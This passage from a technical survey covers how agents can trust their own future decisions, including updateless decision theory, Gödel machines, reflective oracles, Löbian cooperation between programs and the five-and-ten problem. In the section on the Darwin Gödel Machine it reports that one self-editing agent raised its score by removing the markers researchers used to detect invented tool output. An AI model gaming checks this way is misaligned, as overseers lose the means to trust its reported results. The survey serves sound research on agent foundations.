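Some standard ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ · $100 − ½ · $10 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive by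 choosing the response that looks best under the probabilities the agent held before learning how the coin landed.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses all its responses at once. If its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it decides, it has no reason to modify itself. Any policy in which it modifies itself has the same outward behaviour as some policy in which it doesn't, and so is worth no more. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision.

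In the original version, the agent chooses each response separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. An agent with this problem has a good reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to rule the problem out.

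The main theorem is about rewrites that fix a single later response in advance. An example is a robot that could solder its circuits today so that it must do c tomorrow.

1. The soldering is worth as much as an act that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, on the condition that the robot does c tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an act today and an act tomorrow.
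3. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than acting well today and doing tomorrow whatever a calculation of the best combination recommends.
4. By a coordination assumption, the robot is certain that tomorrow's ordinary decision rule will pick the act that this calculation recommends.
5. The robot knows that it will follow that rule. So the soldering is worth no more than the best act it can do today without modifying itself.

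The robot only has to predict how it will decide tomorrow, not what it will do. In this respect the theorem succeeds where the proof-based agent failed. But step 3 is demanding, because the robot must value "whatever I turn out to choose" at least as highly as the best option it could calculate today. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this condition comes close to violating the Vingean requirement.

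So this assumption largely replaces the soundness that the proof-based agent relied on. The theorem shows what an agent must already expect of its later decisions in order to leave them alone, but not how it could come to expect this. The theorem also allows rewrites that are exactly as good as no rewrite, and it applies equally to an agent with a harmful utility function.

An agent with limited computing power would have to learn such confidence. Demski and colleagues hope to use a form of logical induction for this. But updateless decision theory relies on the agent's original probabilities, and the probabilities a logical inductor assigns early on can be almost anything. Their conditions for a realistic theorem are still conjectures.

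The follow-up paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the assumption in step 3. If the robot undervalues its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better. The average error shrinks towards zero for an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns by the method of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. The result needs either a further condition on how the two choices are related or an agent that keeps trying every combination of ordinary acts, though less and less often.

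Even if the proof is correct, an average over many rounds is a weak guarantee here, because the agent could still overvalue a rewrite on rare occasions, and one irreversible rewrite may do the damage. According to the *Abram Demski* page from MATS, a research training programme, Demski also wants to know when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human intellectual progress and the other represents AI progress.

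### Gödel machines and their empirical successors

In 2003, a decade before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that it should. Its axioms describe its hardware, environment, utility function and initial program. While one part of the machine works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that switching to a new program now has higher expected utility than continuing as before. The machine switches when it finds such a proof. Continuing as before includes searching for other rewrites, so if the axioms are correct, a provably better switch is also better than waiting for a later one.

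The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, but Löb's theorem limits which rewrites it can justify. It may be able to prove that a new search procedure finds the same proofs in half the time. To prove that this is an improvement, it must also show that acting on those proofs tends to be good, which is close to proving its own axioms sound. Rewrites whose benefits it can calculate directly, such as a faster way of sorting a list, do not raise this problem. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove.

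The Gödel machine has remained largely theoretical because it is so hard to prove anything useful about a realistic program. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proofs with tests in their *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their program is a coding agent that edits its own code but not the language model it runs on. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions to modify further. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. At least one version raised its score on another measure by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented tool output.

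A version's own score can also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others, therefore judges a version by its descendants' results. This is closer to what the original Gödel machine was meant to evaluate, since the value of a rewrite depends partly on the later rewrites it leads to.

Neither program faces the Löbian obstacle, because neither has to prove anything before it changes itself. They show that a program can improve itself without a proof that its reasoning is sound, but not that it can justify trust in everything a successor will do. Tests cover only the problems the researchers chose and the descendants the program has already produced, and the version that removed the markers had passed its test.

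## The dispute over whether agents can predict themselves and one another

An agent that approves a successor has to predict another agent before that agent acts. In a game, each player has to predict the other, and each prediction depends on the other player's prediction. In *matching pennies*, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Ann should choose what she expects Ben to choose, and Ben should choose the opposite of what he expects Ann to choose. So Ann has to predict Ben's prediction of her choice, which depends on her prediction of his, and so on without end.

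If Ann and Ben are ordinary deterministic programs, they face the same problems as programs A and B, which were set up to predict each other. Running each other's code never ends, and no pair of choices allows both forecasts to be correct.

Reflective oracles make consistent forecasts possible by letting some answers be random. Researchers disagree about whether this explains how agents could predict one another or simply assumes that they can.

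### How players with a shared oracle reach an equilibrium

Game theorists usually resolve matching pennies by letting the players randomize. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, and no player could expect to do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for Ann and Ben each to choose heads with probability ½. If Ann chose heads 60 percent of the time, Ben would do best to choose tails every time, and Ann would then want to switch to tails.

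Classical game theory lists the players separately from the rest of the world and does not explain how a program would arrive at its strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues instead treat each player as a machine inside the environment, with access to the same reflective oracle as everything else there. Let the player's options be 1 and 0, and let u(1) and u(0) be the expected rewards for choosing them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player describes a test machine E that outputs 1 with probability

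½ · (u(1) − u(0) + 1).

The program E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½ exactly when option 1 is better. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½ and uses the answer as its choice. The player never runs E, so the regress does not start. The second recursion theorem lets the players' programs refer to each other's text.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Ann chooses heads with probability p and Ben with probability q.

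- *Ann.* Heads wins with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q, so her test machine outputs 1 with probability q. If q > ½, the oracle makes her choose heads, so p = 1. If q < ½, then p = 0.
- *Ben.* Heads wins with probability 1 − p and tails with probability p, so his test machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. If p < ½, then q = 1, and if p > ½, then q = 0.

If q were above ½, p would be 1, which would make q 0. If q were below ½, p would be 0, which would make q 1. So q must be ½, and so must p, since any other value of p would make q 0 or 1.

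Now suppose that Ann wins only half as much when both choose tails. Heads is worth q to her and tails ½ · (1 − q), and these are equal when q = ⅓. The oracle must now make Ben choose heads a third of the time, although his rewards have not changed. Ann still chooses heads half the time. These probabilities form the Nash equilibrium of the altered game. Neither player intends to randomize, and all the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

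Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games that go on forever. In their equilibrium, each strategy remains the best response even after moves the players never make.

### The grain of truth problem

The players so far know each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other by playing the same game repeatedly. Each player knows their own rewards and sees every move. They start with probabilities for the others' strategies and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning, roughly, that the player assigns positive probability to the strategies the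 others are using.

Each agent plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why we cannot simply add the missing best responses. If Ann's best response is not in the class that Ben considers, he can add it. That changes his beliefs and perhaps his best response, which may now be missing from Ann's class. If she adds it, her best response may change, and so on.

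Kalai and Lehrer gave a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains the strategy that never defects first and, for every t, the strategy that cooperates until round t, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. A player who is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, which is also in the class. But this class leaves out nearly every strategy anyone might use. The class of all strategies is too large, because no probability distribution can give each of its uncountably many members a positive weight. The class of computable strategies is too small, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor is not among its own hypotheses.

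Two impossibility results suggested that no rich class would work. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for games such as matching pennies, no class has all four of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other's actions.
- The class allows simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class only ever takes actions to which the random one gives more than a certain minimum probability.
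- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players of some games cannot learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected rewards. If we add a small random real number to each reward, exact ties have probability zero, so neither player randomizes. If the players learned to predict each other, each would choose the winning response to the other's choice, but only one of them can win each round.

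### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with the class of all strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable strategy. It also contains the best responses that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs:

1. The class contains a mixture of its own strategies that dominates them all, much as the predictor ξ dominates all its hypotheses. Each player uses this mixture to predict each opponent.
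2. With the oracle, a machine can then estimate the expected reward of any action as accurately as it likes.
3. Estimates cannot establish a tie, because two values may differ by less than the accuracy reached so far. The player therefore asks the oracle about a test machine like E. The answer is right if one action is better, and if they tie, either answer will do.
4. A machine with the oracle can carry out all these steps, so the best response is in the class.

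So if all players reason this way in a repeated game with computable rewards, play approaches equilibrium with probability 1. For every ε > 0, there is a time after which play is within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The players do not have to know each other's rewards or assume that their opponents are rational. In matching pennies, players who care little about anything beyond the next round will end up choosing heads about half the time.

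The class avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property. It contains a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what machine number t would do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine on the list. If that machine is number 50, the contrary strategy is certain to choose the other action in round 50, so it gives probability zero to the action the deterministic strategy takes.

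Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own class is countable and does not allow rewards with arbitrary real numbers added. They add that the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value, because the mixture includes machines that may never halt and the oracle determines how to complete their probabilities. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the exact ties that make the players randomize may come from the oracle rather than from anything the players have learned.

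### Why unknown games need exploration

A player that does not know the rules or rewards can stop learning too soon. Suppose the player is almost certain that pressing a button will end all its future rewards. It chooses the best response to its beliefs, so it never presses the button and never finds out whether the button is harmless and profitable.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, choosing each one with the probability it currently assigns to it. It then acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, updates its probabilities and picks again. If it assigns a 1 percent probability to the button being profitable, it will act on that hypothesis in about one period out of a hundred.

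Each period must last until the rewards that matter have arrived. If the player values each round's reward at 90 percent of the previous round's, the first 22 rounds carry 90 percent of the total weight. The player gradually raises this percentage, so the periods get longer.

If every player uses Thompson sampling over all the environments that machines with the oracle can compute, then for every ε, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in any computable game, even one that does not repeat. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist, since each player's environment includes all the others. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are also limit-computable. But a player using Thompson sampling sometimes acts on a hypothesis it thinks unlikely, instead of doing what is best given its beliefs.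 So unlike Kalai and Lehrer's result, this result for unknown games is not about purely rational players.

### Agents that also predict their own actions

AIXI, a model of an ideal reinforcement learner, combines a Solomonoff predictor with planning over possible future actions. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that ordinary machines can generate, so they exclude any environment that contains AIXI itself. If the hypotheses use a reflective oracle instead, they include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. This *reflective AIXI* still treats its own future actions as free choices that it does not have to predict.

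*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, models both its own behaviour and its environment. For each action it could take now, it forecasts the rewards it would receive if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the best forecast. This replaces the search through possible plans. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

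Catt and his co-authors assumed that Self-AIXI's self-model includes the strategy the agent actually follows, but they did not construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues proposed a version in which the self-model and the environment model share a reflective oracle. The self-model then includes the agent's actual strategy, and the environment can contain other agents that use the oracle.

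Accurate self-prediction does not guarantee good choices. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or start on a path that gives 10 if it makes the right second move and nothing otherwise. If it estimates only a 5 percent chance of making that move, it values the path at 0.5 and takes the sure reward. It never reaches the second move, so it never learns that it would have chosen correctly. The argument that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally assumes, roughly, that unusual actions do not lead to situations where the agent expects much less from itself than it could achieve. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

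Their agents go further than Self-AIXI by using a single model to predict a sequence of both their observations and their actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it, so an agent's action can be evidence about the other agents.

This matters when two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3, mutual defection pays each of them 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability 0.9, whatever that choice is, expects 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. This agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory* considers only the effects of an action. Since defecting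 pays more whatever the copy does, the causal agent defects, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues got Nash equilibria because their agents use causal decision theory.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Good forecasts therefore do not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is called subjective because agents may be wrong about what would follow from actions they do not take. Reaching an equilibrium based on the true correlations requires further conditions.

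A Solomonoff prior encourages agents to expect other agents to be similar to them. It assigns higher probability to shorter programs, and a program for a universe with two copies of an agent is hardly longer than a program for a universe with one.

Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative to the reflective oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is a mixture ρ of all the universes that a restricted class of machines can generate with the help of a special oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "After history h, does ρ give the next bit b a probability greater than p?" It therefore answers questions about a mixture that depends on its own answers. A fixed-point argument shows that such an oracle exists. As before, the oracle may answer randomly when the probability is exactly p.

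| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions are about | Any machine with the oracle | One mixture of all the permitted machines |
| Probability that a machine never answers | The oracle divides it among the possible outputs | The mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Calls to the oracle | Unlimited | A machine must fix a limit before each output bit |
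| Planning | Any horizon | A finite number of steps |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original theory, because arbitrary completions do not affect its forecasts. The limited planning is less serious than it sounds, because agents can look further ahead over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a variant of the subjective embedded equilibrium, and their proof does not need the condition that Self-AIXI violates.

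### Sharing an oracle

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. This game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin.

Fallenstein and colleagues show that for each equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. A critic can therefore object that the drivers predict each other correctly because whoever chose the oracle also chose the equilibrium, which the drivers were supposed to work out for themselves.

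The drivers must also have the same oracle. If one has an oracle for keeping left and the other has an oracle for keeping right, each driver expects the other to follow the same convention as she does, and they crash. Either oracle would have worked if both drivers had used it.

One defence of the oracle is that classical game theory does not determine which equilibrium players will reach either. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to show that players can be ordinary parts of the world, and any reflective oracle is enough for that. But defending the oracle this way means giving up the stronger claim that the theory of reflective oracles explains how agents come to agree. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share an oracle. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind.

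The assumption is easier to defend for a single agent predicting itself, because it needs only its own oracle. Whichever reflective oracle the agent uses, its hypothesis class also includes every computable environment, so it can learn about computable opponents. It has no such guarantee about an opponent with a different oracle. The reflective universal inductor does not help here, because agents using it must share a prior as well as an oracle, and it is not known whether each prior has only one such inductor.

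### Getting from a limit to an algorithm

Agents that share an oracle still need a way to compute its answers. Limit-computability gives them a series of guesses, but they never know when they can rely on one. Wyeth and colleagues present computability theory as a conceptual tool for a problem in game theory, not as a practical method. They add that humans have limited computing power, so they must eventually stop predicting one another's predictions, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how this happens.

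Some finite problems can be solved by an algorithm. Suppose the machines in a finite list of n queries consult the oracle only about queries on the list, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which any Nash equilibrium gives acceptable answers to all the queries.

For the machine that asks the oracle about itself once, at the threshold ½, and does the opposite of the answer, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player chooses 1 with probability r, which is also the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other two play a version of matching pennies that forces one of them, the copy player, to choose 1 with probability r as well. The main player gets ½ for choosing 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 1 when the copy player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1 − r. In equilibrium r is ½, as the definition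 of a reflective oracle requires.

A program can therefore find a reflective oracle's answers for a small, closed set of agents. But no one knows a fast way to find equilibria in general, and when there are several, the program has to choose one.

### Reporting a set instead of choosing a number

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, tries to remove an oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. He studies public forecasts that change what they predict, not reflective oracles, but both can have several such answers. In his example, a company's founder asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 the true probability, and the same holds for 0.8 and 0.9. An AI system that could choose among these answers could steer events towards outcomes it preferred. Heitzig still wants the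 oracle's answer to influence people.

His oracle reports a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it gives no answer. The report C must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

C contains exactly the probabilities that could result when a reader narrows the report to any smaller set and acts on that set.

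Enlarging C can only add to the set on the right, because a larger set has more subsets. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operation with this property has a least fixed point, and the oracle reports this fixed point. Kakutani's theorem, by contrast, shows that a fixed point exists but does not identify a particular one. Kripke's truth predicate is also a least fixed point when its construction starts with every sentence undefined.

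The founder's probability of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. Announcing 0.4 would lower it to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on towards 0.1. Suppose the oracle may report only intervals, and that people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single number within it. The smallest self-consistent report is then the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant, which must contain every self-consistent single number and here runs from 0.1 to 0.9. If we round each interval outwards to, say, two decimal places, a program can find the report in a finite number of steps, but the report is only approximately self-consistent.

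The designer must still decide whether to allow only intervals and whether to prefer the smallest report or the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves the second question open. But the designer sets these rules in advance, so they leave the oracle no choice. The oracle also needs information about how people would react to reports it never makes, which is hard to get because only the results of actual reports can be observed.

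The method works less well for the drivers. Suppose a public oracle announces the probability that a driver will keep left. Both drivers keep left if the number is above ½ and right if it is below ½. If the number is exactly ½, or if there is no announcement, they toss coins. The numbers 0, ½ and 1 are all self-consistent. The smallest self-consistent set contains only ½, because both silence and an announcement of ½ produce ½. With ½, the oracle doesn't choose a side, but the drivers end up on a collision course half the time. The even-handed interval runs from 0 to 1 and gives them no information. The drivers need someone to pick a side if they are to pass safely every time.

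## The dispute over using proofs about one's own behaviour to choose actions

Researchers disagree about whether a proof about one's own behaviour is a good basis for choosing an action. Programs that can read one another's source code can predict one another without an oracle, by searching for proofs about what the others will do. When two programs read each other's code, a proof about what one will do usually depends on what the other will do. Some researchers have used this circularity to get programs to cooperate, while others have found that it can make a program take $5 when it could have had $10.

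### FairBot

The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting always pays 1 more, so mutual defection is again the only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that each player submits a program that receives the text of the other program before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates only if its opponent's text is identical to its own. They earn 2 each, and a player who submits anything else earns at most 0. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment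 to one program's code is enough to make the other defect.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied *FairBot*, a program that chooses its move based on what its opponent does rather than how its opponent is written. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. This version has no limit on the length of the proofs, so it is an idealization that no computer could run.

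It is hard to guess what two FairBots do. Each seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, which would leave both without a proof, and so defecting. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first":

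1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves A ∧ B, it also proves A and B separately. PA can prove this, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. From 1 and 2, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they are searching for, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. If one player replaces FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot defects too, and the player who switched earns 0 instead of 2. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium.

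The two FairBots need not have the same source code or even use the same theory. One can search for proofs in PA + Con(PA) and the other in PA + ¬Con(PA). These theories contradict each other, but both prove everything PA proves, including A ∧ B.

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, at least when they can search for long enough proofs, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, except that finding a proof triggers defection instead of cooperation.

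### PrudentBot and the logic GL

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3. Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to avoid this. It cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

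The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone. It needs the stronger theory because of opponents such as FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that it lacks a proof of any particular sentence. PA + Con(PA) can prove that PA lacks this one, because PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent.

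The logic GL turns such matches into short calculations. Let d be "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", f be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot", and p be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot". The definitions give

- d ↔ □⊥
- f ↔ □p
- p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d).

We can work out the truth values height by height, as with "I am unprovable". The last two columns show what happens if PrudentBot uses PA for both conditions, which replaces the third line with p ↔ □f ∧ □¬d.

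| Height | d | p | f | p, with PA only | f, with PA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false | true |
| 2 or more | false | true | true | false | false |

The programs' actual behaviour is the value that holds at all sufficiently large heights. At lower heights, PA proves a contradiction, or proves that it proves one, and so on, none of which is true if PA is sound. PrudentBot and FairBot therefore cooperate, whereas FairBot and the version of PrudentBot that uses only PA both defect. Similar calculations show that PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against CooperateBot.

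Barasz and colleagues call programs whose choices GL can settle in this way *modal agents*. They also prove that a modal agent needs something like PrudentBot's second condition. Suppose that a modal agent X's choice depends only on how its opponent treats X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, so X cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

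No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, since real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code.

### The five-and-ten problem

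The self-fulfilling proof helps FairBot, but a similar proof can make an agent choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so U is always equal to A. The agent knows its own code and the rule for U. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

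(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

This looks like a sensible design, because $10 is obviously worth more and there should be no proof to the contrary. But let P be the sentence (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0):

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent will find.
2. The agent then takes $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
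3. So U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true as well. In classical logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false.
5. So if P has such a proof, P is true.
6. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes $5. (Since the search is limited, step 6 really needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

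Everything the agent proves is true, but it mistakenly treats "if I take $10, I get nothing" as information about what would happen if it took $10. The sentence is true only because the agent does not take $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a sentence a *spurious proof*. Giving the agent more time to think does not help, because a longer search lets it find the spurious proof.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not automatically avoid the problem. The expected value of taking $10 depends on probabilities *given that* the agent takes $10. If the agent is certain it will take $5, calculating these probabilities means dividing zero by zero.

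Demski and Garrabrant discuss several repairs:

- **Changing the search.** The agent could look for any proof of this form, shortest first, and take whichever option the first one favours. In the simple example it takes $10, because the correct proof is very short. But suppose that a complicated calculation determines U, with the same results. The correct proof becomes long, while the spurious one hardly grows, so the agent finds the spurious one first.
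- **Adding uncertainty.** An agent that is only 95 percent sure it faces this problem can still go wrong within that 95 percent. Uncertainty about its own hardware can also mislead it. Suppose an agent always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect turning right to be disastrous just because it imagines itself damaged.
- **Exploring at random.** If the agent occasionally takes each option at random, it can learn from experience what $10 brings. It must not be able to predict when it will do so, or it could treat those occasions as a special case.

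Exploration is the most promising of these, but it needs many similar decisions, and it shows only what happens when the agent acts *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a security job with an employer who can read its code. An unpredictable theft might go unpunished as a one-off lapse. If the agent stole as a policy, the employer would see this in the code and not hire it.

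### When a proof about one's own choice is safe

Two programs from Critch and colleagues show where the five-and-ten agent differs from FairBot. *CIMCIC* cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. *DIMCID* defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. According to Critch and colleagues, it is an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

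*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every program once it can search for long enough proofs. A proof that DIMCID defects would make "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" true, because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID would then find a proof of that sentence and defect. So if there is a proof that DIMCID defects, it does defect, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. This is the same problem as the five-and-ten problem, and the argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour.

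CIMCIC does not have this weakness. It cooperates when it finds its proof, so the "if" part is true and the proof correctly predicts what the opponent will do. CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy, and no opponent can exploit it. An agent can therefore safely take an action because it has proved that the action leads to a good result. Rejecting an action because of a proof that it would lead to a bad result is not safe, since the rejection may be all that makes the proof's conclusion true. But an agent that compares two options has to evaluate the one it will not take.

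A critic could say that FairBot also chooses badly. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their choices at the same moment. By the time the first has found its proof, nothing it prints can affect the second, so it could apparently earn 3 by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can earn 3 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

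The reply is convincing if the question is which program to submit, because the person submitting it can compare FairBot with the alternatives from outside the game. FairBot only follows a rule and does not compare options. The five-and-ten agent has to compare its own options from the inside, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that it cannot look at the problem as a designer does and consider putting different agents in it. FairBot's success therefore does not solve the five-and-ten problem.

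### Cooperation with a proof budget

A program that can be run in practice needs a *proof budget*, a limit on the length of the proofs it searches for. With a budget of k symbols, FairBot becomes the program that Critch and colleagues call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and Duclaux and colleagues call *DupocBot*. The budget seems to strengthen the worry about an endless regress, because a proof about a proof about a proof would presumably exceed any limit.

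Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem that answers this worry. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem states that if the theory proves

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), for all k,

then there is some number k̂ such that the theory proves p(k) for all k above k̂. Critch assumes the following about the theory and its proofs:

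- The theory can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
- If φ has a proof of length k, the theory can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols, for some computable function E, and can itself prove that this is so.

"Fast enough" means that f eventually exceeds E(c · log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed system, so f would only have to grow faster than log k.

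For two copies of DupocBot, p(k) is the statement "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. DupocBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its budget, so the theorem's condition holds and the copies cooperate for every large enough k.

The proof fits in the budget because it contains no chain of proofs about proofs. It follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, but the self-referential sentence C becomes a formula C(k) that covers all budgets at once:

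C(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} C(k) → p(k)),

where g is a function that grows more slowly than f but faster than log k. One argument of fixed length proves C(k) for all large k. To apply it to a particular budget, we only have to write out the number k, which takes 30 binary digits if k is a billion. The length of the proof is therefore a constant plus a small multiple of log k, which is eventually far less than k.

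Critch also extends the result to programs with different source code, provided each program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will, with a budget that allows for the length of the opponent's code.

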